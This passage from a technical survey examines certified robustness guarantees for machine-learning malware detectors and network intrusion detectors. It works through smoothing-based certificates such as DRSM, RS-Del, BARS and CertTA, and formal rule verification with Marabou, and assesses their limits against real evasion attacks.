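However, the certificate covers a quarter of a million altered bytes only if they are close together. In the example, altering six bytes spread across the file, one in each of six malicious windows, could reverse all six votes and produce a benign majority of 13 to 11.

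The table gives DRSM's results on the test set. The last two columns show certified accuracy against any altered run of up to 80 KB and up to 240 KB.

| Windows | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified, 80 KB | Certified, 240 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% |
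| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

Ordinary MalConv was 98.6% accurate. More windows generally raise certified accuracy against short runs, because a short run then affects a smaller share of the votes. But each window contains less evidence, so accuracy on unaltered files falls. Eight windows look like a better choice than 24 for most purposes, since they lose only about four points of certified accuracy at 240 KB and gain 7.5 points of accuracy on unaltered files.

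These figures combine malicious and benign files in roughly equal numbers. We can work out how many of the certified files are malicious only for four windows, using the rule that ties count as malicious. A run that touches two windows can turn a 4–0 benign vote into a tie, so no benign file can be certified. The 12.2% must therefore all be malicious files, and they make up roughly a quarter of the malicious files tested. Saha and colleagues also give no false positive rates for these detectors, and a detector with 90% accuracy could still raise far more false alarms than is acceptable for a malware scanner in practice.

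Short files raise another problem. A 250 KB program fills about three of 24 windows, and the other 21 contain only padding. If the padding windows vote, they all vote the same way because their input is identical, and they outvote the three that contain the program. Saha and colleagues describe no separate rule for padding windows. Without one, a short file's label would depend mainly on its length, and a certificate for it would show little about how well the detector recognises malware.

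### What inserted bytes do to the windows

The argument for fixed windows assumes that bytes outside the altered run stay where they were. Overwriting bytes satisfies this assumption. So does appending bytes to a file shorter than two megabytes, because the new bytes only replace padding.

Inserting a byte earlier in the file can change every window from that point on, because all the later bytes move one place. If an attacker inserts a byte in the first window, each later window loses its last byte and gains the last byte of the window before it. The contents of MalConv's 500-byte blocks shift in the same way. Most windows may still vote as before, but the proof can't rely on this.

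This limits what DRSM certifies. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who can "modify or add" bytes in one unbroken portion, and they count an attack that extends the header at the start of a program as fully within their threat model. Their proof covers the added bytes but not the shift in everything that follows.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shift directly. Its detector also takes a majority vote, over separate chunks of the file, and counts ties as malicious. But the chunk length is fixed, so longer files have more chunks. With 10,000-byte chunks, a 250,000-byte program has 25 votes and a one-megabyte program has 100. This avoids the problem of short files in which most windows contain only padding.

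For overwritten bytes, the certificate is essentially the same as DRSM's. With Δ now the largest number of chunks that a patch may touch, the label "malicious" is safe if

n_malicious ≥ n_benign + 2Δ,

where each n is a number of votes. The factor of 2 is there because a reversed vote takes one from the malicious side and adds one to the benign side. Gibert and colleagues extend the formula to several patches by adding up the values of Δ. This makes the cost of scattered changes explicit. Six patches of two bytes each count as twelve chunks, because each patch might lie across a boundary. A file with 17 malicious and 7 benign votes would have no certificate against them, although they change only twelve bytes in total.

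For insertions, the researchers add a preprocessing step. A Windows program consists of headers and several sections, such as code and data. The step pads each of them to a whole number of chunks, so that every section starts at the beginning of a new chunk. If an attacker adds a new section, it fills its own chunks and the existing ones keep their contents. The attacker gains benign votes but can't remove malicious ones, so the condition becomes

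n_malicious ≥ n_benign + Δ.

With 17 malicious and 7 benign votes, an attacker who adds ten benign chunks only reaches a tie, which still counts as malicious. If he overwrites chunks instead, the detection is guaranteed to survive only five changes. An eleventh added chunk produces a benign majority, and the file format allows him to add it. The monotone detectors that Fleshman and colleagues proposed have no limit on the number of added chunks they can withstand, but their detection rates are lower.

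The realignment protects the sections after an insertion. Bytes inserted in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section, so the number of affected chunks would depend on the section's length as well as on the inserted material. The proof also relies on the program that finds the section boundaries. Since the file's header specifies where the sections begin, an attacker who can safely rearrange the sections may also move the chunk boundaries.

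### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of vote, which can cover insertions anywhere in a file. It makes many copies of the file, deletes each byte of each copy with the same probability p, has MalConv classify what is left of each copy, and returns the majority label. The certificate is stated in edit distance, so it covers any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a stated number, wherever they occur.

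It may seem odd that deleting bytes can protect against inserting them. The reason is that a random deletion sometimes removes everything the attacker added. Let μ be the share of copies of the original file that MalConv labels malicious. If the attacker inserts r bytes, the argument runs as follows:

1. The probability that all r inserted bytes disappear from a copy is pʳ.
2. When they do, the remaining bytes are a random copy of the original file.
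3. A share μ of those copies gets the label "malicious".
4. At least pʳμ of all copies of the altered file are therefore malicious, even if every other copy gets the label "benign".

The label stays the same as long as pʳμ ≥ 0.5. With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.99, this holds for up to 136 inserted bytes.

A similar argument works for deletions, in the other direction. With probability pʳ, a random copy of the original file loses all r bytes that the attacker will delete, and is then a random copy of the shortened file. If a share b of the shortened file's copies is benign, at least pʳb of the original's copies must be benign too. Only 1 − μ of them are, so b is at most (1 − μ)/pʳ. This bound stays at or below one half for up to 780 deleted bytes. The limit is higher because the attacker adds nothing that could influence the copies.

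A substitution combines the disadvantages of both, since the attacker removes an original byte and adds a new one. The proof now compares only copies from which all r affected positions have disappeared. These make up a share pʳ of the copies of either file, and they look exactly the same for both. At most 1 − μ of the original's copies are benign, so at least pʳ − (1 − μ) of the altered file's copies are malicious. Requiring this to be at least one half gives

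pʳ ≥ 1.5 − μ.

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so this condition also covers any mixture of edits. The table shows the resulting limits for the example.

| What the attacker may do | Condition | Certified number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Insert bytes | pʳμ ≥ 0.5 | 136 |
| Delete bytes | pʳ ≥ 2(1 − μ) | 780 |
| Substitute bytes, or combine all three | pʳ ≥ 1.5 − μ | 134 |

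These limits agree with the paper's formulas, but the paper counts edits from the altered file back to the original. Its formula for deletions therefore covers an attacker's insertions, and vice versa.

As with Gaussian smoothing, the detector has to estimate μ from a sample. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to certify it, with an error probability of 5% for each certificate. That is high for a security product, though lowering it would reduce the radius only slightly.

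### Accuracy and radius of random deletion

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. They built Sleipnir2 from malware in a public repository and benign files from a Windows 7 installation with over 300 added software packages. VTFeed contains files that users submitted to VirusTotal during two weeks in 2020. The radius in the table is the median number of edits of any kind, and the last column compares it with file size.

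| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Median share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | No certificate | No certificate |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | No certificate | No certificate |
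| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 0.012% |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 is 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. The median certified radius is 137 bytes, the largest possible with 4,000 copies at this deletion rate, so a better classifier could hardly increase it.

MalConv can, surprisingly, recognise malware from 0.5% of a file. For a 250 KB program, that leaves about 1,250 bytes in each copy. Together, 1,000 copies include over 99% of the file's bytes, but no single copy preserves much of their original order. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector may rely on signals that survive deletion, such as the file's size and the frequency of each byte value. They also suspect that these datasets are easy. The results on VTFeed support this suspicion, since a 99% deletion rate reduced accuracy by twelve points there but by less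 than one point on Sleipnir2, for the same radius. Padding can easily change a file's size and byte frequencies, so a detector that depends on them could be fragile outside its certified region.

With MalConv's threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector missed 6.8% of unaltered malware at a deletion rate of 99.5%. The study doesn't show how many files would keep their certificates at the stricter limit of 0.1%.

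### Giving malicious files a larger radius

A majority vote protects malicious and benign labels equally, but attackers rarely want a benign file to look malicious. Huang and colleagues therefore lowered the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file. If 5% of the copies are enough to flag it, an attacker has to get more than 95% of them classified as benign. To avoid extra false alarms, they also set a stricter standard for MalConv to label any single copy malicious.

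Lowering the threshold from a simple majority to 5% raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and reduced it for benign files from 137 to 10. The detector still missed about 7% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. A 1% threshold raised the median for malicious files only to 582, far below the theoretical limit of 918, so the 5% threshold had already provided most of the benefit. Against evasion, the 5% threshold looks clearly better than a simple majority because it quadruples the radius for malicious files with almost no loss in detection.

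The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. A disassembler first works out where each instruction begins and ends. Accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 96.8% at a deletion rate of 99.5%, and the median radius was 137 instructions or other units, many of which contain several bytes. Working with instructions is closer to how an attacker edits code. But one changed byte can alter how the disassembler divides the bytes after it, so a small edit to the file can count as many edited instructions.

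### How the certificates compare with real files and attacks

The median radius and its share of file size imply that a typical Sleipnir2 program is about 250 KB and a typical VTFeed program about 560 KB. A radius of 137 bytes is therefore tiny relative to the program, and even the 578-byte radius for malicious files is only about 0.2% of a 250 KB program.

A certified radius of a few hundred bytes can still matter. Huang and colleagues ran a set of YARA rules, a common form of signature, on a sample of VTFeed files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so changing that many bytes would be enough to evade it. Published attacks that edit only a program's headers also fall within this radius, with median edit distances of 17 and 58 bytes. Other attacks are far outside it. Moving pieces of code to another part of the file changed a median of 17.2 KB, filling unused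 space 34.7 KB, and adding sections from benign programs 2.1 MB.

DRSM's certificates cover changes a thousand times as large, but only in one place and without shifting the rest of the file. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks don't keep to a single patch. Gibert and colleagues reply that RS-Del's radius of 128 bytes is too small for the strongest attacks, which usually change thousands. Both objections are correct, since DRSM's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who makes a few scattered edits and RS-Del's doesn't cover one who overwrites a long block.

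A company could run both detectors and flag a file if either one does. Any malicious file certified by one detector would then stay flagged throughout that certified region, whatever the other detector does. The combination would also raise every false alarm that either detector raises, and it would still have no proof against thousands of scattered edits, such as those from rewriting a program's code.

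### Masking features and malware that rewrites itself

Randomized ablation applies a similar idea to a fixed list of entries. It masks most of them at random, leaving k of d visible, and takes a majority vote over many such copies. Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with a version of randomized ablation that works on raw bytes. That version certifies robustness only to substitutions, and its certified accuracy was lower than RS-Del's at every radius when the masking and deletion rates were equal.

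The same method can work on a detector's features. If an attacker changes r features, the probability that a copy shows none of them is C(d − r, k)/C(d, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The argument for substitutions then gives the condition

C(d − r, k)/C(d, k) ≥ 1.5 − μ.

This has an advantage over the boxes in the BODMAS study because each of the r features may change by any amount. It also works with any classifier that can handle masked features, including decision trees.

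Whether such a certificate helps against metamorphic malware depends on how many features change when the malware rewrites its own code. It does this as it spreads, so that each copy has different bytes but behaves the same way. If a detector uses EMBER's 2,381 features but is given only 119 of them (5%) at a time, and μ is 0.99, the formula certifies arbitrary changes to 13 features.

Real edits to a program easily exceed a radius of 13 features. Adding a single byte changes the file's length, which changes every nonzero proportion among EMBER's 256 byte proportions. If the program contains all 256 byte values, that one byte changes at least 256 features, most of them only slightly. The certificate counts each as a full change, so it doesn't cover even this one-byte edit.

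More masking would increase the radius, but not enough to be practical. To certify changes to 256 features, each copy could leave at most six of the 2,381 features unmasked, and the classifier would have to label more than 99.5% of these copies correctly. Rewriting a program's code usually changes other features as well, such as the sizes of its sections and the randomness of its bytes.

A certified radius in feature space doesn't by itself support a claim of robustness to metamorphic malware. Researchers would also have to collect rewritten versions of a program, compute their feature vectors and count the entries in each that differ from the original's. If a version's count is within the radius, the certificate covers that version. Researchers can't conclude that it covers versions nobody has collected unless they also prove that the rewriting can't change more features than the radius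 allows.

Developers could make such a limit more realistic by choosing features that rewriting a program usually doesn't change, such as the functions it imports. They could also mask related features as a group, so that a change to all 256 byte proportions counts as one change. Rewriting might still change most of the groups, and a detector with few groups has so few votes that changing a small number of them could reverse its decision.

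Another option is to convert each program to a standard form before computing its features, so that variants of the same malware produce similar vectors. Huang and colleagues point out that this can't fully undo attacks that move code around, because such attacks can include conditions whose outcome the attacker knows but an analysis program has to work out. Working it out is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

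## What can be certified about network traffic?

Researchers have certified intrusion detectors against small changes to flow features, and against padding and delays combined with extra packets. They have also proved rules that hold for every flow that fits a given description. None of these guarantees covers everything attackers can do to their traffic, partly because one change to a flow usually alters several features at once.

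### Units, dependence and control

Flow features, such as durations, byte counts, packet counts and yes-or-no flags, differ in their units and distributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *BARS* that the gaps between packets follow an exponential distribution while packet sizes don't. Smoothing that adds equal noise to every feature therefore suits this data poorly. The same amount of noise may make no difference in one feature but move the input across the detector's decision boundary in another, and the sensitive feature then limits the certified radius for all of them.

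Features also depend on one another. Suppose a flow has ten packets of 100 bytes and lasts one second. If the attacker adds ten packets of 60 bytes within that second, the packet count and packet rate double, the byte count rises from 1,000 to 1,600, and the average packet size falls to 80 bytes. As with program files, a certified region that treats the features as independent contains many impossible combinations and may still exclude the combination the attacker produces.

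An attacker controls only some features of network traffic. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) calls a feature directly controllable if the sender can set it precisely. Examples are packet sizes, the destination port and TCP flags (markers that open, close or manage a connection). Flow rates and two-way timing are indirectly controllable, because they depend on both sides' behaviour. The number of bytes the server sends back is uncontrollable.

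These difficulties also affect testing. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (2025) explains that gradient methods can't be applied directly, because some steps between the packets and the classifier have no gradient and the altered traffic must still work. Its software combines adversarial attack methods with an SMT solver to find test inputs that real traffic could produce. Operators can use these inputs to find weaknesses and retrain the classifier, but the method doesn't certify robustness.

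### Fitting the noise to each feature

BARS is a form of randomized smoothing that learns a different amount of noise for each feature. In its linear version, it draws standard Gaussian noise and multiplies the part for feature i by a weight wᵢ. If a share pA of the noisy copies gets the most common label, the vote stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

(δ₁/w₁)² + (δ₂/w₂)² + … + (δ_d/w_d)² ≤ (Φ⁻¹(pA))².

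The certified region is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched along some features and squeezed along others. Suppose a detector has two rescaled features, flow duration with a weight of 0.5 and window size with a weight of 0.1, and pA is 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28. The attacker can change the duration by up to 0.64 or the window size by up to 0.128 without reversing the vote, but not both by the full amount. If the attacker changes the duration by 0.4, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.10 in the window size.

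BARS learns the weights in two stages:

1. It adjusts the relative weights so that noisy copies end up close to the decision boundary. Copies with the wrong label move back towards the correct side, and copies with the correct label move towards the boundary. An extra term in the training goal favours large weights, so that no feature ends up with needlessly little noise.
2. It multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which starts at zero and rises until the average certified radius on the training data stops growing.

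BARS trains separate noise for each class of traffic, but the detector does not know the class of a new flow in advance. The proof assumes that the original and altered flows receive the same noise. If the detector chose the noise from a first guess at the class, an attacker could change the guess and therefore the noise, and the proof would no longer apply.

A more general version of BARS passes the noise through a non-linear function Ψ, which allows distributions other than the Gaussian. It gave the largest radii in the study, but its printed theorem has a serious limitation. The theorem guarantees the same label if the original flow receives the noise Ψ(ε) and the altered flow receives

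Ψ(Ψ⁻¹(δ) + ε) − δ.

In the linear version, Ψ(ε) is wε, so this expression becomes w(δ/w + ε) − δ = wε. Both flows receive the same noise, and the certificate works as intended. With a non-linear Ψ, the noise for the altered flow generally depends on δ, which isn't available to the detector. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a detector with one fixed noise distribution gives both flows the same label, so the linear results are the reliable ones.

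### What the BARS results show

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three systems. Kitsune learns to reconstruct benign traffic and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is high. CADE looks for traffic that belongs to none of the classes it has learned. ACID assigns each flow to a known class, such as benign traffic or a particular attack. The table gives the average certified radius, counting misclassified flows as zero. CROWN-IBP, the verifier in the first column, combines interval bounds with linear relaxation.

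| System and traffic | CROWN-IBP | Equal noise | BARS, linear | BARS, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign | 0.281 | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | Not possible | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
| ACID, request flood | Not possible | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| ACID, botnet traffic | Not possible | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

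BARS computes its radius by averaging over the features, treating each as if it were the only one to change. This measure favours stretched regions. In the two-feature example above, the average of 0.64 and 0.128 is 0.384. A detector with equal noise and a radius of 0.3 would have a lower average but would tolerate more than twice as large a change in window size. It would therefore be the safer detector if window size is the easier feature for the attacker to change.

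Only the ACID results bear directly on evasion. BARS doesn't certify traffic that Kitsune flags, so Kitsune's certificates show that benign traffic will stay labelled benign. This can limit false alarms, but attackers also want the label "benign", and a larger certified region around benign traffic gives them more inputs that will get that label. Kitsune's average radius rose from 0.46 with 32 of its reconstruction networks to 4.55 with two, at almost the same detection performance. Wang and colleagues describe the smaller version as more robust, but it may be easier to evade. CADE's certificates show that a flow will still be recognised as familiar traffic, which doesn't guarantee that it will still be labelled an attack.

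Even within ACID, the certified changes are small. For the request flood, the two smallest radii were 0.052 for the initial window size and 0.094 for the longest gap between packets in the forward direction. These figures come from the general version, so the caution about its proof applies, but they show which features the detector is sensitive to. An attacker has considerable influence over both features because they describe the sender's own packets.

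Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on noisy copies and attacked it with changes of up to 0.2 in every feature. These changes extend well beyond the region that the average radii for password guessing suggest, so the table measures resistance to particular attacks and does not provide a guarantee.

| Attack on FTP password guessing | Original ACID | Equal noise | BARS, linear | BARS, general |
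|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 31% | 11% | 28% | 20% |
| Gradient attack | 100% | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| Blind perturbations from a trained generator | 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% |

Retraining helped, but the last attack still succeeded in 85% of cases. The attacks altered feature vectors rather than packets, so their success rates on real packets could be lower. The clearest practical benefit was for CADE, whose overall false positive rate fell from 3.5% to 2.2% with noise from linear BARS, without an increase in missed detections. The new rate is still far above the limits common in malware detection.

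Smoothing has become the usual approach for traffic because it is faster than verifiers and works on more detectors. On 1,000 inputs to Kitsune, smoothing with linear BARS took 14 seconds, while the verifiers CROWN-IBP and the more precise α-CROWN took 194 seconds and almost four hours. Part of the gap comes from the test, which had to run the verifiers 100 times with different limits to find each radius. The verifiers couldn't certify ACID because it uses sine-based functions, for which nobody had worked out suitable linear bounds. Smoothing needs only the detector's labels, so it worked for all three systems.

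### Padding, delays and dummy packets together

BARS requires a fixed list of features, so it doesn't apply to detectors that read the sequence of packets. Dummy packets, which an attacker adds only to disguise traffic, are a particular problem for these detectors because each one shifts the position of every later packet, just as an inserted byte shifts the rest of a file.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness against such insertions together with padding and delays. Padding and delays are additive changes because they increase the size or arrival time of an existing packet, while inserting a packet is a discrete change. CertTA's smoothing accounts for both when it produces the altered copies on which the detector votes, and its certified region covers combinations of them.

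A simple scheme, which is not CertTA's own formula, illustrates how such a combined certificate can work. Suppose the program deletes each packet with probability p, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the rescaled sizes and arrival times of the remaining packets. A share μ of the noisy copies of the original flow gets the label "malicious". The attacker changes the original packets by a total L2 distance d and adds r dummy packets.

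1. With probability pʳ, all the dummy packets disappear from a copy.
2. What remains is a copy of the original packets with their padding and delays.
3. By the argument for Gaussian smoothing, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − d/σ) of these copies are labelled malicious.
4. The vote therefore stays malicious as long as pʳ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − d/σ) ≥ 0.5.

The table shows the result when p is 0.9 and μ is 0.99.

| Padding and delay, d/σ | Dummy packets covered |
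|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |

Padding and dummy packets share one limit, so the more the attacker uses of one, the less the certificate allows of the other. Deletion can also achieve less on short flows, because a flow has far fewer packets than a program has bytes. At a deletion rate of 90%, a flow of 30 packets is left with about three, which may be too few for a detector to recognise an attack.

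Yan and colleagues applied CertTA to six traffic classifiers that between them use flow statistics, packet sequences and raw bytes. They used two datasets and three attacks that generate evasive traffic in different ways, and compared CertTA with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, BARS and RS-Del, the random deletion method that Huang and colleagues developed for program files. They report that CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than the other three methods, with only a minimal loss of performance on unaltered traffic. The advantage over Gaussian smoothing and RS-Del is plausible because Gaussian noise alone doesn't account for insertions, and random deletion alone isn't designed for many small changes to size and timing.

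Yan and colleagues also paired the certified classifier with an anomaly detector. The classifier is meant to withstand small changes to the traffic, which stay within its certified region, and the detector to catch large ones. They report a consistently high defence rate across weak and strong attacks, but only the robustness to small changes is proven. An attacker, especially one who knows that both are in use, may find a change that lies outside the certified region but that the detector does not flag.

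A shortened reproduction of the method's main robustness experiment, with one classifier and one dataset, takes about six hours of computing even with the trained models supplied. The full set of experiments might take several weeks. These times include training attack programs and evaluating thousands of flows, so they do not indicate the delay for a single flow in use.

### Noise only in features the attacker controls

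Li's method is also a form of smoothing, but for detectors built on large language models. Such a detector converts a flow's features to text, from which the model predicts the type of traffic. Li adds Gaussian noise only to the directly controllable features before they are converted. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 of these features, HIKARI-2021 has 25 and RT-IoT2022 has 27. The certified radius is the usual σΦ⁻¹(pA), but it applies only to changes in these features.

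Language models trained on clean traffic classified noisy input poorly. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was between 14% and 33% in three of four combinations of model and dataset, no better than guessing, and 57% in the fourth. Li then fine-tuned the models on each training flow and two noisy copies of it. Certified accuracy rose to between 68% and 100% on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021 but stayed at 24% or below on RT-IoT2022. Using four noisy copies raised it on RT-IoT2022 to 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 69% for Qwen3-8B.

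Li's method beat smoothing with noise in all features by up to 72 percentage points, and on CIC-IDS-2018 it cut the share of flows on which the detector abstained from 68% to 8%. Most of this improvement came from using the same kind of noise in training and certification, rather than from the choice of features. Li had trained the models in that comparison with noise only in the controllable features. When Li trained the competing models with noise in all features, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Results with noise in a random selection of features differed from those with noise in the controllable ones by less than 2 points on average. The controllable features are still the sensible choice, because a certificate for a random selection would cover changes the attacker can't make and omit some that he can.

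In Li's threat model, the attacker can change every controllable feature by up to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 of its range, but the certificate uses L2 distance. If all n features change by ε, the L2 distance is ε√n. The table gives this distance for two datasets.

| Change in every controllable feature | CIC-IDS-2018 (14 features) | HIKARI-2021 (25 features) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
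| 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.50 |

For changes of 0.05, Li reports certified accuracy of 55% to 100% on these two datasets. Larger changes are harder to certify against. Li classifies only 200 noisy copies per certificate because each copy requires a run of the language model. With so few copies, the radius can't exceed about 0.46 when σ is 0.25, which is too small to certify any flow against a change of 0.15 in every controllable feature. Raising σ to 1.00 raises this limit, but the median radii in the study still reached only about 0.96.

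At every noise level Li tested, the median certified radius is also too small to cover a change to a single TCP flag. A flag is either 0 or 1, so changing one moves the flow by a distance of 1. A real attacker can set some flags freely, and a certificate that assumes a maximum distance of 0.15 doesn't protect against that. Li still calls the certificate conservative for flags, because an attacker held to that limit can't change one. The 0.15 limit also rules out changes to the protocol feature in RT-IoT2022, whose three values are spaced 0.5 apart.

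The certificate also assumes that all the other features stay the same. An attacker who sends more packets changes the packet count, which is directly controllable, and also the flow rate, which Li classes as indirectly controllable and leaves without noise. The resulting flow lies outside the certified region, however small the change. Indirectly controllable features are the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues described for software. Adding noise to these features too would cover more real changes, but the language model would probably have to handle more noise.

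### Rules for every flow of a certain kind

Smoothing certifies one flow at a time. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) instead proves global properties of a small neural network. An expert uses the language Vehicle to write rules about what attacks and normal traffic look like. Vehicle translates the rules for Marabou, a complete SMT-based verifier, which checks that the neural network obeys them for every possible input.

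The detector reads the first ten packets of a flow: their sizes, directions and TCP flags, and the gaps between them. It also gets the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two computers. Flood and colleagues avoid averages and similar statistics, because these depend on other features in ways that Vehicle can't easily express. One of their rules, called GoodHTTP, requires the label "benign" for every flow that meets all of these conditions:

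- The first three packets open a TCP connection in the normal way, with the expected sizes, flags and directions.
- The next two are a web request within a stated range of sizes and a normal acknowledgement.
- The gaps between packets are short, and the later packets carry a reasonable amount of data.
- Enough time has passed since the last flow between the two computers.

A companion rule covers Hulk, a program that floods a web server with requests. The rule keeps the other conditions but applies when too little time has passed since the last flow. The detector should then classify the flow as malicious, because the requests in a flood may each look normal but arrive in quick succession. If the detector satisfies this rule, an attacker can't disguise the flood by varying the request size within the permitted range. The attacker can still slow the flood until the rule no longer applies,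 but a slower flood does less harm.

Training and verification go together:

1. A gradient search looks for flows that meet a rule's conditions but get the wrong label. Training adds them with the label that the rule requires.
2. Marabou checks the network and returns a counterexample if the rule still fails.
3. A person examines the counterexample. If no real traffic could look like that, for instance because a duration is negative, the person rewrites the rule to exclude it.

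Some rules needed more than 40 such revisions. In the initial experiment, which tested a detector for the scanning tool nmap, ordinary training produced a network that satisfied none of the rules, or even narrower versions of them. After training with counterexamples, the network satisfied them and classified basic nmap traffic perfectly.

Verification takes a lot of computation when a rule has many alternatives. Each of ten packets can travel in either direction, which gives 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations to check. For flooding attacks, Flood and colleagues therefore kept only four common patterns of direction, which account for about 60% of the malicious training flows and need 16 checks. Network size also affects verification time, as the times for GoodHTTP show.

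| Parameters | Verification time |
|---|---|
| 43,776 | 41 seconds |
| 449,154 | 239 seconds |
| 963,330 | 1,023 seconds |
| 1,750,274 | 5,661 seconds |
| 2,842,882 | 19,708 seconds |

The largest network has 65 times as many parameters as the smallest but took 480 times as long to verify, about five and a half hours. Developers can verify a network once, before deployment, whereas smoothing has to classify many copies of each flow. But each time they revise the detector, they have to run the verifier again to get a new proof.

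Flood and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first deterministic verification of neural networks for intrusion detection. Wang and colleagues had already run CROWN-IBP and two more precise verifiers on Kitsune and CADE in 2023, although only as a comparison for BARS. Proving hand-written rules about attacks appears to be new.

### Better detection on unfamiliar traffic

The rules were also meant to help detectors generalize, since those trained on one dataset often fail on another. Flood and colleagues trained on attacks from CIC-IDS-2017 and tested on CIC-IDS-2018 and on attack traffic they generated with different bandwidths, page sizes and padding. Half of each test set was benign. The table gives the scores, which the paper calls both F1 and accuracy. LUCID is an established detector for flooding attacks.

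| Test traffic | Ordinary training | LUCID | Training with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding, CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.558 | 0.542 | 0.911 |
| Flooding, generated | 0.562 | 0.547 | 0.952 |
| SSH password guessing, CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.446 | Not tested | 0.887 |
| FTP password guessing, generated | 0.491 | Not tested | 0.894 |

The network improved on password guessing even though it was trained only on flooding attacks. Both kinds of attack open many connections in quick succession, and training with the rules had made the network sensitive to this pattern.

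Local robustness gave no such benefit. Flood and colleagues trained a network to keep its label when features change by up to 0.1, and verified that it did so around each input point. It scored only 0.579 on new data, about the same as a network with ordinary training. A small box around a known flow contains mostly near-identical flows, along with feature combinations that no real traffic produces. The network can't learn from these what a flood looks like on a faster connection or with a larger page. A developer who certifies a detector against small changes shouldn't expect it to recognise new traffic any better.

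However, the rules contain a good deal of knowledge about the test attacks. Flood and colleagues wrote them for flooding attacks and then tested on flooding attacks, while LUCID was not given such rules. Testing the rules alone as a simple detector would have shown how much the neural network adds.

Flood and colleagues also ran BARS on one of their verified networks, and it produced radii well above 1 for features that range only from 0 to 1. The noise pushed most values below zero, and resetting them to the valid range left the network's prediction unchanged. A region larger than the full range of possible values doesn't help find the detector's weak points. This is one result on a network trained with unusual constraints, and Flood and colleagues accept that BARS works in more general settings. But it shows that a large certified radius can result from how a method handles invalid values.

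A verifier can also find weaknesses. Flood and colleagues used Marabou to search for changes to the sender's packets that would evade a separate detector of SQL injection, an attack that sends database commands through a web form. They allowed features only to increase, as with padding or delay. Delaying packets was by far the most effective change, padding had to be much larger to work, and switching on TCP flags never worked by itself. The detector scored only 0.81 to begin with and had no robust training, so this ranking may not hold for other detectors.

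### Who checks the rules?

A verifier can prove that a detector obeys a rule, but not that the rule is right. If an expert writes a rule that labels some kind of harmless traffic as malicious, a detector proven to obey it is guaranteed to raise false alarms.

In this study, the same people wrote and checked the rules, partly by reading counterexamples. This works well for finding rules that cover impossible traffic, but it misses a wrong rule that the detector obeys, because that rule produces no counterexamples. It is also tempting to keep narrowing a rule until the detector passes. Each revision may be reasonable, but the final proof covers less than the original rule, and a reader who sees only "verified" won't know how much less.

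Flood and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real flows that meet the conditions of at least one rule. Rules for malicious traffic covered all the flooding and SSH attacks in the test data, but the rules that the network provably obeys covered only 83% of the flooding flows and 57% of the SSH flows. In the training data, those figures were 66% and 41%. The proof doesn't apply to the remaining attacks, although the detector may still recognise them. Rules for benign traffic covered only 0.1% to 11%, depending on the dataset, so most benign traffic has no guarantee against a false alarm.

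Coverage reveals rules that match no real traffic, but a rule can have high coverage because it is too broad. As printed, one of the rules for flooding attacks requires the label "malicious" for any flow that isn't a normal web connection over TCP. That would include ordinary DNS lookups, which usually use UDP. The rule may be harmless if the detector handles only web traffic, but a detector that followed it on a general network would raise constant false alarms. Counting the benign flows that meet the conditions of the malicious rules would expose the problem.

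The paper's formula for the Hulk rule also ends with "benign" where, according to the explanation, it should say "malicious", almost certainly a misprint. If the same error occurred in the file given to the verifier, Marabou could prove that the detector lets floods through, and the result would still read "verified". Someone other than the rule's author should therefore review each rule and test it on labelled traffic that was not used to write it. Analysts who write signatures for conventional intrusion detection do similar work, and Flood and colleagues say their own rules require comparable expertise.

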